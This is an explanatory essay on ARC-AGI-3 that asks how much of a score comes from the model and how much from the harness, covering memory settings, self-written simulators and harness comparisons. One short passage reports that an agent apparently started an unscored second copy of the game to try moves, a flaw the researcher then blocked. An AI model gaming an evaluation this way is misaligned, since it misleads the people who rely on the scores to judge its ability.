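# Do benchmark scores obtained with simulators a model writes for itself measure the model or the harness?

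## What are the model, the harness and a simulator the model writes?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. In early benchmarks for language models, most tasks were a single question with one graded answer. In many newer ones, the system takes dozens or hundreds of steps to repair a software project, operate a website or play an unfamiliar game, and each action changes what it sees next. To do this, a language model needs other software, called a harness, to show it the state of the task, carry out its choices and record what has happened. The harness affects the score, although the score is usually published under the model's name alone.

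Some harnesses also let the model write programs during the test. A model playing a game may write a simulator of it, check the simulator against the moves it has already made, and search it for a winning sequence before making its next move in the real game. The same model can score very differently when it is allowed to do this. To decide what such a score measures, we need to know what the model, the harness and the simulator each do.

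### Model, harness and tool

The model is the trained network that turns an input into text or a request for an action. Its weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same when the software around it changes. On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. It has no memory between calls and no loop, according to Hugging Face's developer glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026).

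The harness is the software around the model during a test: the prompts, memory, tools, control loop and stopping rules. "Scaffold" is a common synonym. Some engineers use "scaffold" only for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but in the broad usage the harness is everything except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* instead distinguishes an agent harness, which enables a model to act, from an evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records the runs and grades them. An agent is the model together with its agent harness, so evaluating an agent means evaluating both.

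A tool is an operation that the harness offers to the model, such as running code, reading a file or searching the web. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, other software performs the operation, and the result is added to the conversation. Likewise, the model cannot by itself run a simulator it has written. It needs a harness to supply an interpreter and a place to keep the file.

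### ARC-AGI-3

This question has become most pressing for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the format of these games, which it calls environments. At each turn the player sees a frame, which is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours, or a short sequence of frames that shows an animation. The player responds with one action. Each game allows some subset of five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell.

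The player receives no instructions or stated goal, so it has to find out what the keys do, which objects matter and what counts as winning. The designers also left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of other games or of human symbols gives little help. Each game has at least six levels in a fixed sequence. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine mechanics the player has already met. In the public game LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol and has to make it match a target by touching markers that change it, before the player's energy runs out.

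Only the first exposure to a game counts. The foundation had about ten untrained members of the public try each game and included the game only if at least two completed every level. Some games are harder for people than others. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten participants solved one public game, r11l, while six of twelve solved another, tr87. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. Tool calls and reasoning steps do not count as actions because they don't change the game.

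The foundation divides the games into a public set of 25, a semi-private set of 55 and a fully private set of 55. Anyone can play and study the public games. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves, to show that a high public score may mean little. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. This set is called semi-private because testing sends the games to the providers' servers, where they could leak even under agreements that forbid the providers to keep the data. The foundation uses the fully private set for its prize competition.

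The foundation's documents conflict on which set of games is harder. The April technical report describes the public games as intentionally easier, for both people and AI. ARC Prize's testing policy, as it stood in November 2026, describes the public set as harder and predicts higher scores on the semi-private set. The policy gives no reason for the reversal. Until someone explains it, a gap between a system's public and semi-private scores is weak evidence of anything, including special preparation for the public games.

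### One turn of play

The foundation's basic test condition is the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every provider and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. A turn begins when the game returns a frame. The harness converts the frame to text and adds part of the history and a short system prompt telling the model that it is playing a game and should try to win.

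All of this has to fit into the context window, the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The largest Claude models can hold up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), but accuracy and recall decline as the window fills. What goes into the window therefore matters, and at this point in the turn the harness determines it.

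The model reads the input, usually reasons at length in private text, and writes a visible reply that names an action and may include notes for later. In a harness with tools, it could first request that code be run, read the output, and request more. In "The Duck", which won the first milestone prize in the 2026 competition, a small open model plays by writing and running Python in a live session, according to ARC Prize. The Standard harness enables neither code execution nor web search, although the technical report says that a provider could run its own tools behind its interface, where the foundation cannot see them.

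The harness then turns the model's reply into a move. According to the documentation for ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, the harness accepts either free text that contains the name of an available action or a structured reply with exactly one action. A click needs whole-number coordinates from 0 to 63. If a structured reply is malformed, the harness prompts the model again instead of guessing the intended action. It then sends the action to the game, whose own code determines the result. The harness also ends the attempt if the agent has used five times the human baseline number of actions on a level.

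Before the next turn, the harness selects which parts of the history to give the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness did this in July 2026. After every action, it discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the record of moves and the brief notes beside them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. A full frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most about forty frames, while a game may take hundreds of moves.

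Two settings change this. Retained reasoning keeps the model's hidden reasoning available from one action to the next. Compaction condenses a long history into a shorter state instead of deleting its oldest part. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its compaction produces an encrypted item that people cannot read, which carries earlier state and reasoning forward in fewer tokens. Anthropic's version summarises the earlier parts of the conversation. ARC Prize now also tests some models with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the provider's own context management, and labels the two sets of results separately.

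Using default settings does not remove the problem, because defaults differ even between models from the same company. Anthropic's interface keeps earlier reasoning by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, but strips it for Claude Haiku 4.5. A tester who changes only the model's name may therefore also change whether the agent keeps its earlier reasoning.

### Simulators, tests and planning programs

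A harness with a code interpreter and lasting files can support three further aids. The most important is the simulator, also called an executable world model, which is a program the model writes during the test to predict what the environment will do next. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, defines it as a persistent hypothesis about the environment that the agent writes in runnable code. "Persistent" means that the program stays in the agent's workspace and the agent maintains it from turn to turn, unlike a throwaway script.

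*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the game LS20. Its harness, also called Schema, has the model write a program that takes the current observation, the program's record of the state and a proposed action, and predicts the next observation. In the example, the program predicts that the key the player carries will stay orange, but the key turns blue in the game. The program lacked a rule for a marker that changes colours, and the mismatch helps the model find the missing rule. After adding the rule, the model can feed the program's predictions back into the program to simulate many moves ahead without taking an action in the game.

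Self-written tests are programs the model writes to check its own work. In ARC-AGI-3 these are usually replay checks, which run the recorded actions through the simulator and compare its predictions with what the agent observed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a case from tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model execute code, and Astra wrote a file, `sync_state.py`, that checked its predictions against the observations.

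These self-written tests give the model information but don't count towards its score. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, the benchmark's own test suite determines whether a repair passes. The information from a self-written test is also limited. Rodionov points out that a simulator that passes a replay check agrees with the recorded history but may still be wrong about situations the agent has not met. For example, the LS20 program would have passed every replay until the key first touched the colour marker.

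A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. One example is `maze_solver.py`, which Astra wrote for navigation in tu93. In Schema, the model sets a target and picks a search method, such as breadth-first search, which tries all one-move sequences, then all two-move sequences, and so on. The harness runs the search inside the simulator and returns a plan, or reports that it found none within the limits the model set. The model may also write its own search procedure. A planner takes the rules from the simulator, so if the simulator is faulty, the plans it finds may not work in the real game.

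### Where a simulator comes from

Two agents that both use a simulator can deserve very different amounts of credit for it. The credit most clearly belongs to the model when it works out the rules from its own observations and chooses how to express them. Rodionov's flexible-interface agents come close to this. Their prompts require an executable model of the game but leave its structure to the agent.

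Developers often supply more. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an earlier system whose workspace contains three template files when play begins: one for how the game changes, one for reconstructing and drawing its state, and one for planning. The templates contain only empty interfaces, so the model has to write every rule of the particular game. The workspace also includes ready-made programs for replay checks and for executing plans step by step. These files and programs contain no information about any particular game, but they reflect a person's judgement that the way to master an unknown game is to separate its state from its dynamics, test the result and plan inside it. An unaided player would have to supply that judgement itself. Schema similarly provides a fixed prediction interface and built-in search methods, while the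 model writes the rules.

A developer can go further and supply the rules. Rodionov contrasts his agents with LLM+P, an older system in which people write a formal description of the available actions and their effects, and the language model only translates each problem for a conventional planner. In ARC-AGI-3, supplying the rules would give away most of what the player has to discover.

A simulator can also be a copy of the real environment. Rodionov audited his early experiments and found that an agent with broad access to its computer could start a second copy of the game and try moves there without being scored. GPT-5.4 appears to have done this in one old run. Such a simulator predicts perfectly and requires no understanding from the model. Rodionov discarded the results from the vulnerable set-ups and changed the software to block a second copy, which the official competition does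 not allow either.

### Three readings of one score

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write a benchmark score as B(M, H), the result of model M under harness H. They count context construction, tool calls, parsing, retries, summarising and stopping as harness decisions, so every score on a long task depends on both the model and the harness, though published results tend to name only the model.

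Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, achieved an RHAE of 99.2% on the 25 public games in the Schema harness. This score could reflect a property of the model, that Fable 5 can learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. That reading is safe only if the result holds up reasonably well under other harnesses, or if there is a good reason to treat Schema as the harness that lets the ability show. The score could also reflect a property of the harness, that Schema makes models good at unfamiliar games. Supporting that reading requires evidence from several models, each tested with and without Schema. Or the score could describe only the pair, meaning that Fable 5 in Schema scored 99.2% on these games. This last reading is true, but it gives no basis for predicting the score with a different model or harness.

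Zhang and colleagues hold that a score is well defined only as a measure of the whole agent. That seems right for a single score in isolation, although further experiments can support the other readings. People who run and build these systems already tend to interpret scores differently. ARC Prize treats Astra's results in PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Zeng and colleagues conclude from their results that frontier models have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use it.

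A model needs some harness to play a game of several hundred moves, because without a loop it answers once and stops. The technical report describes the official leaderboard as using no harness, on the grounds that a future general intelligence should not need task-specific help. But the leaderboard still uses a thin harness, which has its own rules about what the model sees and remembers and so can still affect the score.

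A simulator the model writes is harder to assign to the model or the harness than a memory setting is. The model writes the simulator's rules, but the harness supplies the interpreter, often the instruction to write the simulator, and sometimes the template and the checks. If B(M, H) rises when H begins to allow or require such a simulator, the question is whether the rise is evidence about M, about H, or only about the two together.

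## How can a simulator raise a score?

A simulator raises a score by letting the agent do trial and error outside the game. ARC-AGI-3 counts every move an agent makes in the real game, but not the moves it tries in its own simulator. The agent still has to use some real moves to learn the rules, and the gain depends on how well it turns what it learns into a simulator that predicts the game.

In both Rodionov's May 2026 agent and Zeng and colleagues' Schema, the model acts, writes code for the rules it has inferred, checks the code against the record of play and repairs it. It then searches for a plan inside this simulator and carries the plan out until a prediction fails. Rodionov's agent consists of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, working in a folder of Python files, and a scripted controller that starts each game and sends the same prompts in all of them. In Schema, the model has a set of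 tools and decides when to use each one.

### Learning the rules

The agent begins with single moves, to see what each one does. For every move, the harness records the frame before it, the move itself and the frame after it. The model then writes a program that has to reproduce this record. Schema fixes the form of the program:

(predicted frame, new state) = P(state, current frame, action)

The state is the program's memory, which holds facts that the current frame does not show, such as the direction a patrol last moved. The model writes the code that identifies objects from the coloured cells and the code that computes what an action does to them.

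In a replay check, Schema lists every step where the prediction differs from the observation, including on whether the level was won or lost, and shows the model both versions. In the first report for the LS20 example with the unexpected colour change, 138 of 139 steps were correct. After the model added the missing rule, all 139 were correct.

In the successor to his May agent, Rodionov checks the simulator by running it from the start of each recorded attempt to the end and comparing every frame with the recording. Schema instead gives the program the true frame before each prediction. A simulator with no faults passes both tests. If there is a fault, an early error in a forward run can carry into all the later frames, while Schema's method shows more directly which step went wrong.

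Checking the whole history matters because a repair can break something that used to work. In the game AR25, the player moves shapes and mirrors until the reflections cover a target. Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on this game with the replay check switched off. On level 3 the model changed how its program identified the selected piece, because a target was covering the usual marker. After the change, the program correctly predicted only one of the 16 recorded steps from level 1, down from all 16.

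Models make similar mistakes when they write no simulator. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which covers 160 replays and reasoning traces, reports that a common failure is for models to understand an action's local effect but form a false picture of the game as a whole. A replay check should catch some of these errors, since a false general rule will often contradict the record, but ARC Prize did not test whether it does.

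A program that stored every recorded frame and played it back could pass the check without predicting anything new. Rodionov's controller therefore keeps prompting the model to simplify its code and replace special cases with shared rules. The reasoning is that, of the many programs that fit a short record, the simpler ones are more likely to work in new situations.

### Planning and acting

Once the program predicts well, the harness can search it for a route to a goal. On the LS20 level with the colour marker, Schema's breadth-first search expanded 2,496 nodes, covering 795 distinct states, and returned a 15-step plan. The harness can also search for a position where the model can test a rule it is unsure about, so the simulator saves moves on exploration too.

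Knowing the rules is not enough for efficient play. On level 5 of LS20, the player has to meet a moving marker at the right moment and still have enough energy to reach the goal. In a run without the planning tools, the model began the level with a program that passed all 252 replay checks, but the model worked out its routes by hand and needed 233 actions. With the planning tools, it needed 65 actions. These are single runs, so some of the difference may be luck.

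When Schema carries out a plan, it gets the program's prediction before each move, makes the move and compares the prediction with the result. If they match, it makes the next move without calling the model. At the first mismatch, it drops the rest of the plan and returns the unexpected result to the model. Rodionov's May agent has a plan executor that does much the same, but the model can also send moves straight to the game, and only the prompt tells it to use the executor and to fix any mismatch before continuing.

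Level 2 of LS20 shows why it helps to stop a plan when the program's prediction fails. The player has limited energy and can refuel at yellow stations, each of which works only once. In a run without the check during play, the model assumed that the stations were reusable and committed to a 43-move plan. The first move contradicted the program, because the station disappeared when the player left it. The harness carried out the other 42 moves anyway, and the player ran out of energy.

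Some designers still prefer to let the agent continue after a wrong prediction. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) logs the first wrong prediction and carries on with its plan. It stops for other reasons, such as when the level ends or when the same move keeps hitting an obstacle without changing any pixels. Continuing avoids interrupting a good plan over a harmless error, but it risks wasting moves when the error matters.

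The developer and the model contribute different parts of the loop:

| Part of the loop | May 2026 agent | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Record of play | Developer | Developer |
| Rules and state of the game | Model, in the developer's file templates | Model, behind the developer's prediction interface |
| Replay check | Developer's programs; the prompt tells the model to run them after every change | Developer's tool; the model decides when to run it |
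| Search for a plan | Model writes the planner | Model sets the goal and uses the developer's search methods or its own |
| Carrying out the plan | Developer's executor, which the model can bypass | Developer's harness, which checks every move |

The developer's parts contain no game-specific rules, but the public games may still have influenced them. Rodionov developed mostly on LS20, and he regards the private games as the real test of whether his tools are general.

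### How RHAE rewards a plan

For each level the agent completes, RHAE uses its number of actions, a, and the human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

ARC Prize's scoring documentation sets the baseline for each level at the upper median, which is the third-best player out of four or five. Because the ratio is squared, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. The cap of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. The formula in the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the report's text, the documentation, and Zeng and colleagues all give the maximum as 115%.

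These rules changed soon after the benchmark's release. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, until 14 April 2026 the baseline was the second-best player and the cap was 100%. The same play can therefore score higher now than it did in March.

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. An agent that completes the level by trial and error in 60 actions scores (20/60)², or about 11%. Another agent explores for 14 actions, writes a simulator, uses it to find an 8-move plan, and carries out the plan. It uses 22 actions in total and scores (20/22)², or about 83%, however many moves it tried in the simulator.

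Suppose the simulator is wrong, the 8-move plan fails, and the agent uses 4 more actions to investigate before carrying out a correct 8-move plan. If the agent plays the failed plan to the end, it uses 34 actions in total and scores about 35%. If the harness stops the failed plan after 2 moves, the agent uses 28 actions and scores 51%. A wasted move also lowers the score more when the agent has used fewer actions. Going from 22 actions to 23 lowers the score by seven percentage points, while going from 60 to 61 lowers it by less than half a point.

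The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. If the agent completes the first k of n levels, the formula is:

game score = min[(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)]

S₁ is the score for level 1, S₂ the score for level 2, and so on. The first term limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes four of five levels cannot score more than 66.7%. The benchmark score is the mean over all games.

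Later levels carry more weight, so the scoring favours an agent that learns early and reuses what it has learned. In a six-level game, the first level counts for about 5% of the score and the last for about 29%. A rule that the model works out on level 1 stays in the program, so exploring an early level can save moves on the levels that count most while lowering the score only slightly. In the game m0r0, Rodionov's agent with GPT-5.5 scored 67% even though it used 2,441 actions, more than twice the human total of 1,107 in Zeng and colleagues' table, so most of the wasted actions must have been on a few levels.

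Because a level can score up to 115%, high scores on some levels can also make up for low scores on others. An agent that earns the maximum on the first five levels of a six-level game and takes 29% more actions than the human baseline on the last still scores 99%. A score near 100% therefore does not mean that the agent matched the baseline on every level.

The official tests stop an agent at five times the human baseline. Because the levels come in a fixed order, this prevents the agent from reaching later levels, where it might have used the rules it had just learned. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the cutoff hardly affects scores because a level completed at that point would earn only 4%, but that accounts only for the score lost on the level itself. Rodionov allowed 1,500 actions per level in his own runs, which gives an agent that starts slowly more chance to reach later levels.

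Resets count as actions, but tool calls and reasoning do not, so planning in a simulator does not lower the score. It still takes time and money. In Rodionov's July experiments, a typical game took about four and a half hours and the longest took 53. He ran the experiments on flat-rate subscriptions. In preliminary tests, paying by the token cost roughly five times what he had projected from the subscription runs.

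The design of the harness affects how many model calls a plan takes. In early versions of the agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, the model had one tool for running code and another for making moves. It kept switching between them and working out the state of the game again, so a single plan took many calls. The designers solved this by letting the model make its moves from inside the code.

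A simulator can also recover some of its cost over a long game. Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with a basic harness on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. Schema cost more on the early levels but less on levels 9 to 14. Overall, it cost about 15% less per completed level.

### When the simulator is wrong

Rodionov suspects that some of his agent's worst results came from settling too early on a wrong program, then refining it and planning inside it instead of considering alternatives. With GPT-5.5 the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games, but in dc22 it made 1,586 moves without finishing the first level. It scored 58% on ft09, while the older GPT-5.4 scored 100%. Differences this large could also reflect ordinary variation between runs. Rodionov suggests two remedies, which he had not tested. The model could keep several hypotheses and choose moves that could prove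 its current program wrong, or several agents could build separate simulators while only one of them plays.

A wrong rule can also pass replay checks for a while. In one DiG-bench game, the player has to discover which strings of letters the game accepts. In Zeng and colleagues' run, the game accepted "a", and GPT-6 Astra guessed that a string must end in "a". The game then rejected "b", "c", "d" and "ab", which was consistent with the guess, but it next rejected "ba", which was not. The model then guessed that a string must start and end with "a", which fit the results until the game accepted "ac". Using its third rule, that a string must contain more a's than b's, the model answered all eight quiz questions correctly. Each of the two wrong rules would have passed a replay check just before the query that disproved it.

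The goal of a game is even harder to check this way. Until the agent completes a level, the record contains no example of winning, so any guess about the goal passes unless it counts a position the agent has already visited as a win. A failed search can help, because Schema reports whether the search ran out of its allowance or exhausted all the positions it could reach. People have completed every level, so if an exhaustive search finds no solution, the player may be in a dead end, or the program may have a rule or the goal wrong.

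Exact matching creates a different problem, because a model can spend hours on drawing code that does nothing for its plans. Rodionov's July verifier requires every cell of the 64 by 64 frame to match once any animation has finished. A small difference may be the first sign of a hidden rule, as the colour change was in LS20, but it may also be decoration that has no effect on play. As a compromise, Rodionov lets the model override details it cannot explain, and the verifier reports each override as a warning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* ignores differences in the status display altogether, which saves effort but assumes that the program doesn't need anything the display shows.

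### Earlier and later systems

Planning inside a learned model is much older than language models. Dyna (1990) learned both from real experience and from experience its own model generated. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) planned its moves in board games and Atari games with a neural network trained to predict what mattered for planning. Systems like Schema instead write the model of the environment as ordinary code. A person can read this code, and the language model can edit it during the game without changing its own weights.

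Two systems from 2024 established this approach with language models. WorldCoder, by Tang, Key and Ellis, learned Python programs that predict how an environment changes and what it rewards, and revised them when their predictions didn't match experience. Code World Models, by Dainese and colleagues, wrote simulators from recordings of past play, using a tree search to decide which versions of the code to improve or repair. Zeng and colleagues point out that in these systems the language model wrote code within a learning procedure that people had fixed in advance, and that people usually supplied the state description too. In Schema the model does more of the work, because it also decides how to represent the game, when to revise the program and what to try next.

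Several more systems for ARC-AGI-3 followed Rodionov's May agent. In *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), the model that plays the game can have a second agent build a simulator. In the game tr87, the player changes symbols to satisfy rules shown on the screen. Tycho's simulator for this game gained a way to translate symbols in several steps on level 4, and panels that change together on level 5. The program could then search for the right setting of all 12 panels. In OPINE-World, one agent plays while another rewrites the simulator and looks for cases that break it. Retrodict requires a proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent makes any more moves.

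ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists what these systems cost to run on the public games and the scores their developers reported. Retrodict cost $654 and scored 99.9%, while *Tycho* cost $2,986 and scored 100%. DreamTeam, which divides the work among six agents that share a simulator, cost $18,000 and scored 38.1%. A simulator and a large budget therefore don't guarantee a high score. The figures don't show which design is best, because the systems also use different models.

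Models can also do part of this work without running any code. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for the notes it carries forward in the Standard harness. In the game s5i5, for example, it recorded the level, the position of a rotating part and the lengths of the mechanisms in a single line, and wrote plans in the same shorthand. The model still has to test its rules and search for plans in its own reasoning, because it has no interpreter to run the notes.

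## How far do ARC-AGI-3 scores move when only the harness changes?

On a single ARC-AGI-3 game, a new harness can raise a model's score from zero to almost 100% or make no difference. The best-controlled test across a whole set of games is ARC Prize's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize says neither harness let Astra run code, so the gap is due to memory, not simulators.

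In several other well-known comparisons, the games, the model's settings or the tester changed along with the harness. The table lists the main results of 2026. "Official" scores use the minimal interface that ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness. The official score for Claude Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). NVIDIA tested the same model in its own agent system, AVO (Agentic Variation Operators).

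| Model | Harness | Games | Score | Cost | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | Variant of TR87 | 0.0% | – | ARC Prize |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Duke | Variant of TR87 | 97.1% | – | ARC Prize |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | BP35 | 0.0% | – | ARC Prize |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Duke | BP35 | 0.0% | – | ARC Prize |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private set | 7.8% | – | ARC Prize |
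| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public set | 13.3% | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Retained reasoning and compaction | Public set | 38.3% | – | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 (high effort) | Official | Semi-private set | 30.2% | – | ARC Prize |
| Claude Opus 5 | AVO | Public set | 100% | – | NVIDIA |
| Claude Fable 5 | Schema | Public set | 99.2% | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra (max effort) | Standard | Semi-private set | 62.7% | $26,098 | ARC Prize |
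| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | Provider Adapter | Semi-private set | 99.9% | $18,817 | ARC Prize |

### The Duke harness

Before releasing the benchmark, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses with access to only three of the public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33. A team at Duke University built one that lets the model run Python code on its record of past moves, so it can retrieve the part it needs instead of reading every old frame. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the Duke agent solved all three games in about as many actions as people took.

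ARC Prize then tried the harnesses on the full public set. With Claude Opus 4.6, the Duke harness raised the score on a variant of TR87 from 0.0% to 97.1%. On BP35, the model scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

The technical report concludes that models are not held back by reading the frames or replying in the right format, since the same model can solve a game through the same interface when it has suitable help. That seems right. The report also concludes that success with a specially engineered harness does not carry over from games its designers have seen to games they have not. The TR87 result counts against this, because TR87 was not one of the three games the Duke team worked from. Their harness worked on one new game and failed on another, and two games are too few to tell which outcome is more common.

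The same team also entered ARC Prize's community leaderboard with an agent that searches the game logs and runs Python scripts on them. Its self-reported score on the public set is 50.2%. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games when the benchmark came out.

The test did not show how much of the gain on TR87 came from running code, because the Duke harness gave the model an interpreter and a better way to consult its history at the same time. Such tools also do not guarantee a high score. In May, ARC Prize adapted an existing agent harness called OpenClaw to play the games and allowed it both memory and code execution. It scored 5.2% on the public set and cost $2,912 to run.

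### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI staff read some of the attempts and saw the model spend a long time on each action and make little progress. They traced much of this to the official harness's limited memory, which forced the model to work out the game again at every turn.

OpenAI then ran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as many output tokens. For comparison, OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

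Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness on the same public games, so the two settings added 25 percentage points. Starting from the better-known 7.8% would give a gain of 30.5 points, but 5.5 of those points come from switching to a different set of games.

OpenAI reports that each setting helped, but it gives a score only for the two together. It also changed the length limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens. This probably made little difference, since most of the text is game grids, which OpenAI's software splits into one token per character. OpenAI was also testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score, which is a more general reason for caution. ARC Prize's later test of Astra found a larger effect in the same direction, which makes the result easier to believe.

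OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which conditions are fair. OpenAI points out that it trains its models to keep their reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex both use these settings. The technology news site The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, so that people can compare models fairly. They also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked some features.

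The same harness can suit some models better than others. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, often replied with only the name of an action, so they left themselves almost no notes. In June, ARC Prize rewrote the system prompt to tell models explicitly that they could pass context to the next turn.

The six models already scored were not retested because that would have cost an estimated $40,000, so scores from before June come from a slightly different harness than later ones. At release, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. These gaps are small enough that the old prompt may have affected the order.

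### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

ARC Prize's test of Astra is stronger evidence than OpenAI's test of Sol. ARC Prize is an outside organisation, and it tested both harnesses on the same 55 games, which the public cannot study. It also repeated the comparison at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in percentage points |
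|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in each harness, and they come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses depends on the model's effort setting. It is 35.9 points when both runs use max effort and 45.1 points when both use high effort.

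In the Standard harness, scores rise from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at max. In the Provider Adapter harness, they stay between 96.7% and 99.9%. One explanation is that extra reasoning partly makes up for lost memory, because a model that has to work out the game again every turn benefits from thinking longer. This fits what OpenAI saw in Sol's attempts. However, the Provider Adapter scores are so close to the maximum that a benefit from extra effort might not show. Differences of a point or two between these scores are probably chance, since ARC Prize runs each test once and the highest effort level did not give the highest score.

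Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with reasoning switched off as it did at low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. With private reasoning off, the model may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. At low effort, it may think in private and lose that reasoning after each move. Comparing the length of Astra's notes at the two settings would be a simple way to check.

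The Provider Adapter harness was cheaper at every effort level, so the higher scores did not come from spending more. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, counting public and semi-private games together, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast. At max effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

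None of this seems to involve running code. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* states that code execution is off by default and that a model's configuration file will declare any tool the foundation enables. ARC Prize describes the Provider Adapter harness as having only preserved reasoning and compaction, and mentions a place to run code only for a separate test of Astra in PRO-LONG. The remaining possibility is that OpenAI ran its own tools behind its interface.

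The best-known harness gap in ARC-AGI-3 is therefore evidence about the effect of letting a model remember its own reasoning, not about what an executable simulator adds. It also makes the simulator's contribution harder to estimate, because harnesses with simulators usually improve the agent's memory too, if only by storing what it has learned in files. If such a harness outscores the Standard one, the gain may come from better memory rather than the simulator.

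### Comparisons that change more than the harness

The gap NVIDIA reports for Claude Opus 5, apparently the largest after the Duke test, can't be attributed to the harness alone. The subtitle of NVIDIA's announcement presents AVO as taking the model from a 30% baseline to 100%. The baseline, 30.2%, is a semi-private score at high reasoning effort, the only level ARC Prize had time to test. The 100% is a public-set score at a different effort level, from a test NVIDIA ran itself. NVIDIA acknowledges in the text of the announcement that the difference does not directly measure AVO's contribution. Measuring that would require running Opus 5 at the same effort on the public games in both harnesses.

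AVO's score is still informative about simulators because the system completed all 183 levels of the public set in 6,624 actions without a layer for building a world model. NVIDIA first built AVO to speed up code for graphics chips, and deliberately did not add such a layer when it adapted the system to ARC-AGI-3. The agent plays the game directly and keeps what it has learned in a persistent memory. A supervisor redirects it when it stops making progress.

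A model can thus reach the maximum score in a harness that doesn't require it to write a simulator. But AVO is a coding agent, so Opus 5 could have written one without being told to. The software company Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Opus 5 in a harness with shell and file tools, which would also have let it write a simulator.

NVIDIA also compares AVO with VISTA, another direct-play harness, which completed the same 183 levels with Opus 5 in 7,542 actions. AVO used about 12% fewer actions on the same games with the same model family. But VISTA's main version shows the model an image of each frame, while AVO supplies a grid of text, and the two also manage memory differently. The results therefore rank the two systems on this set without showing why AVO was more efficient.

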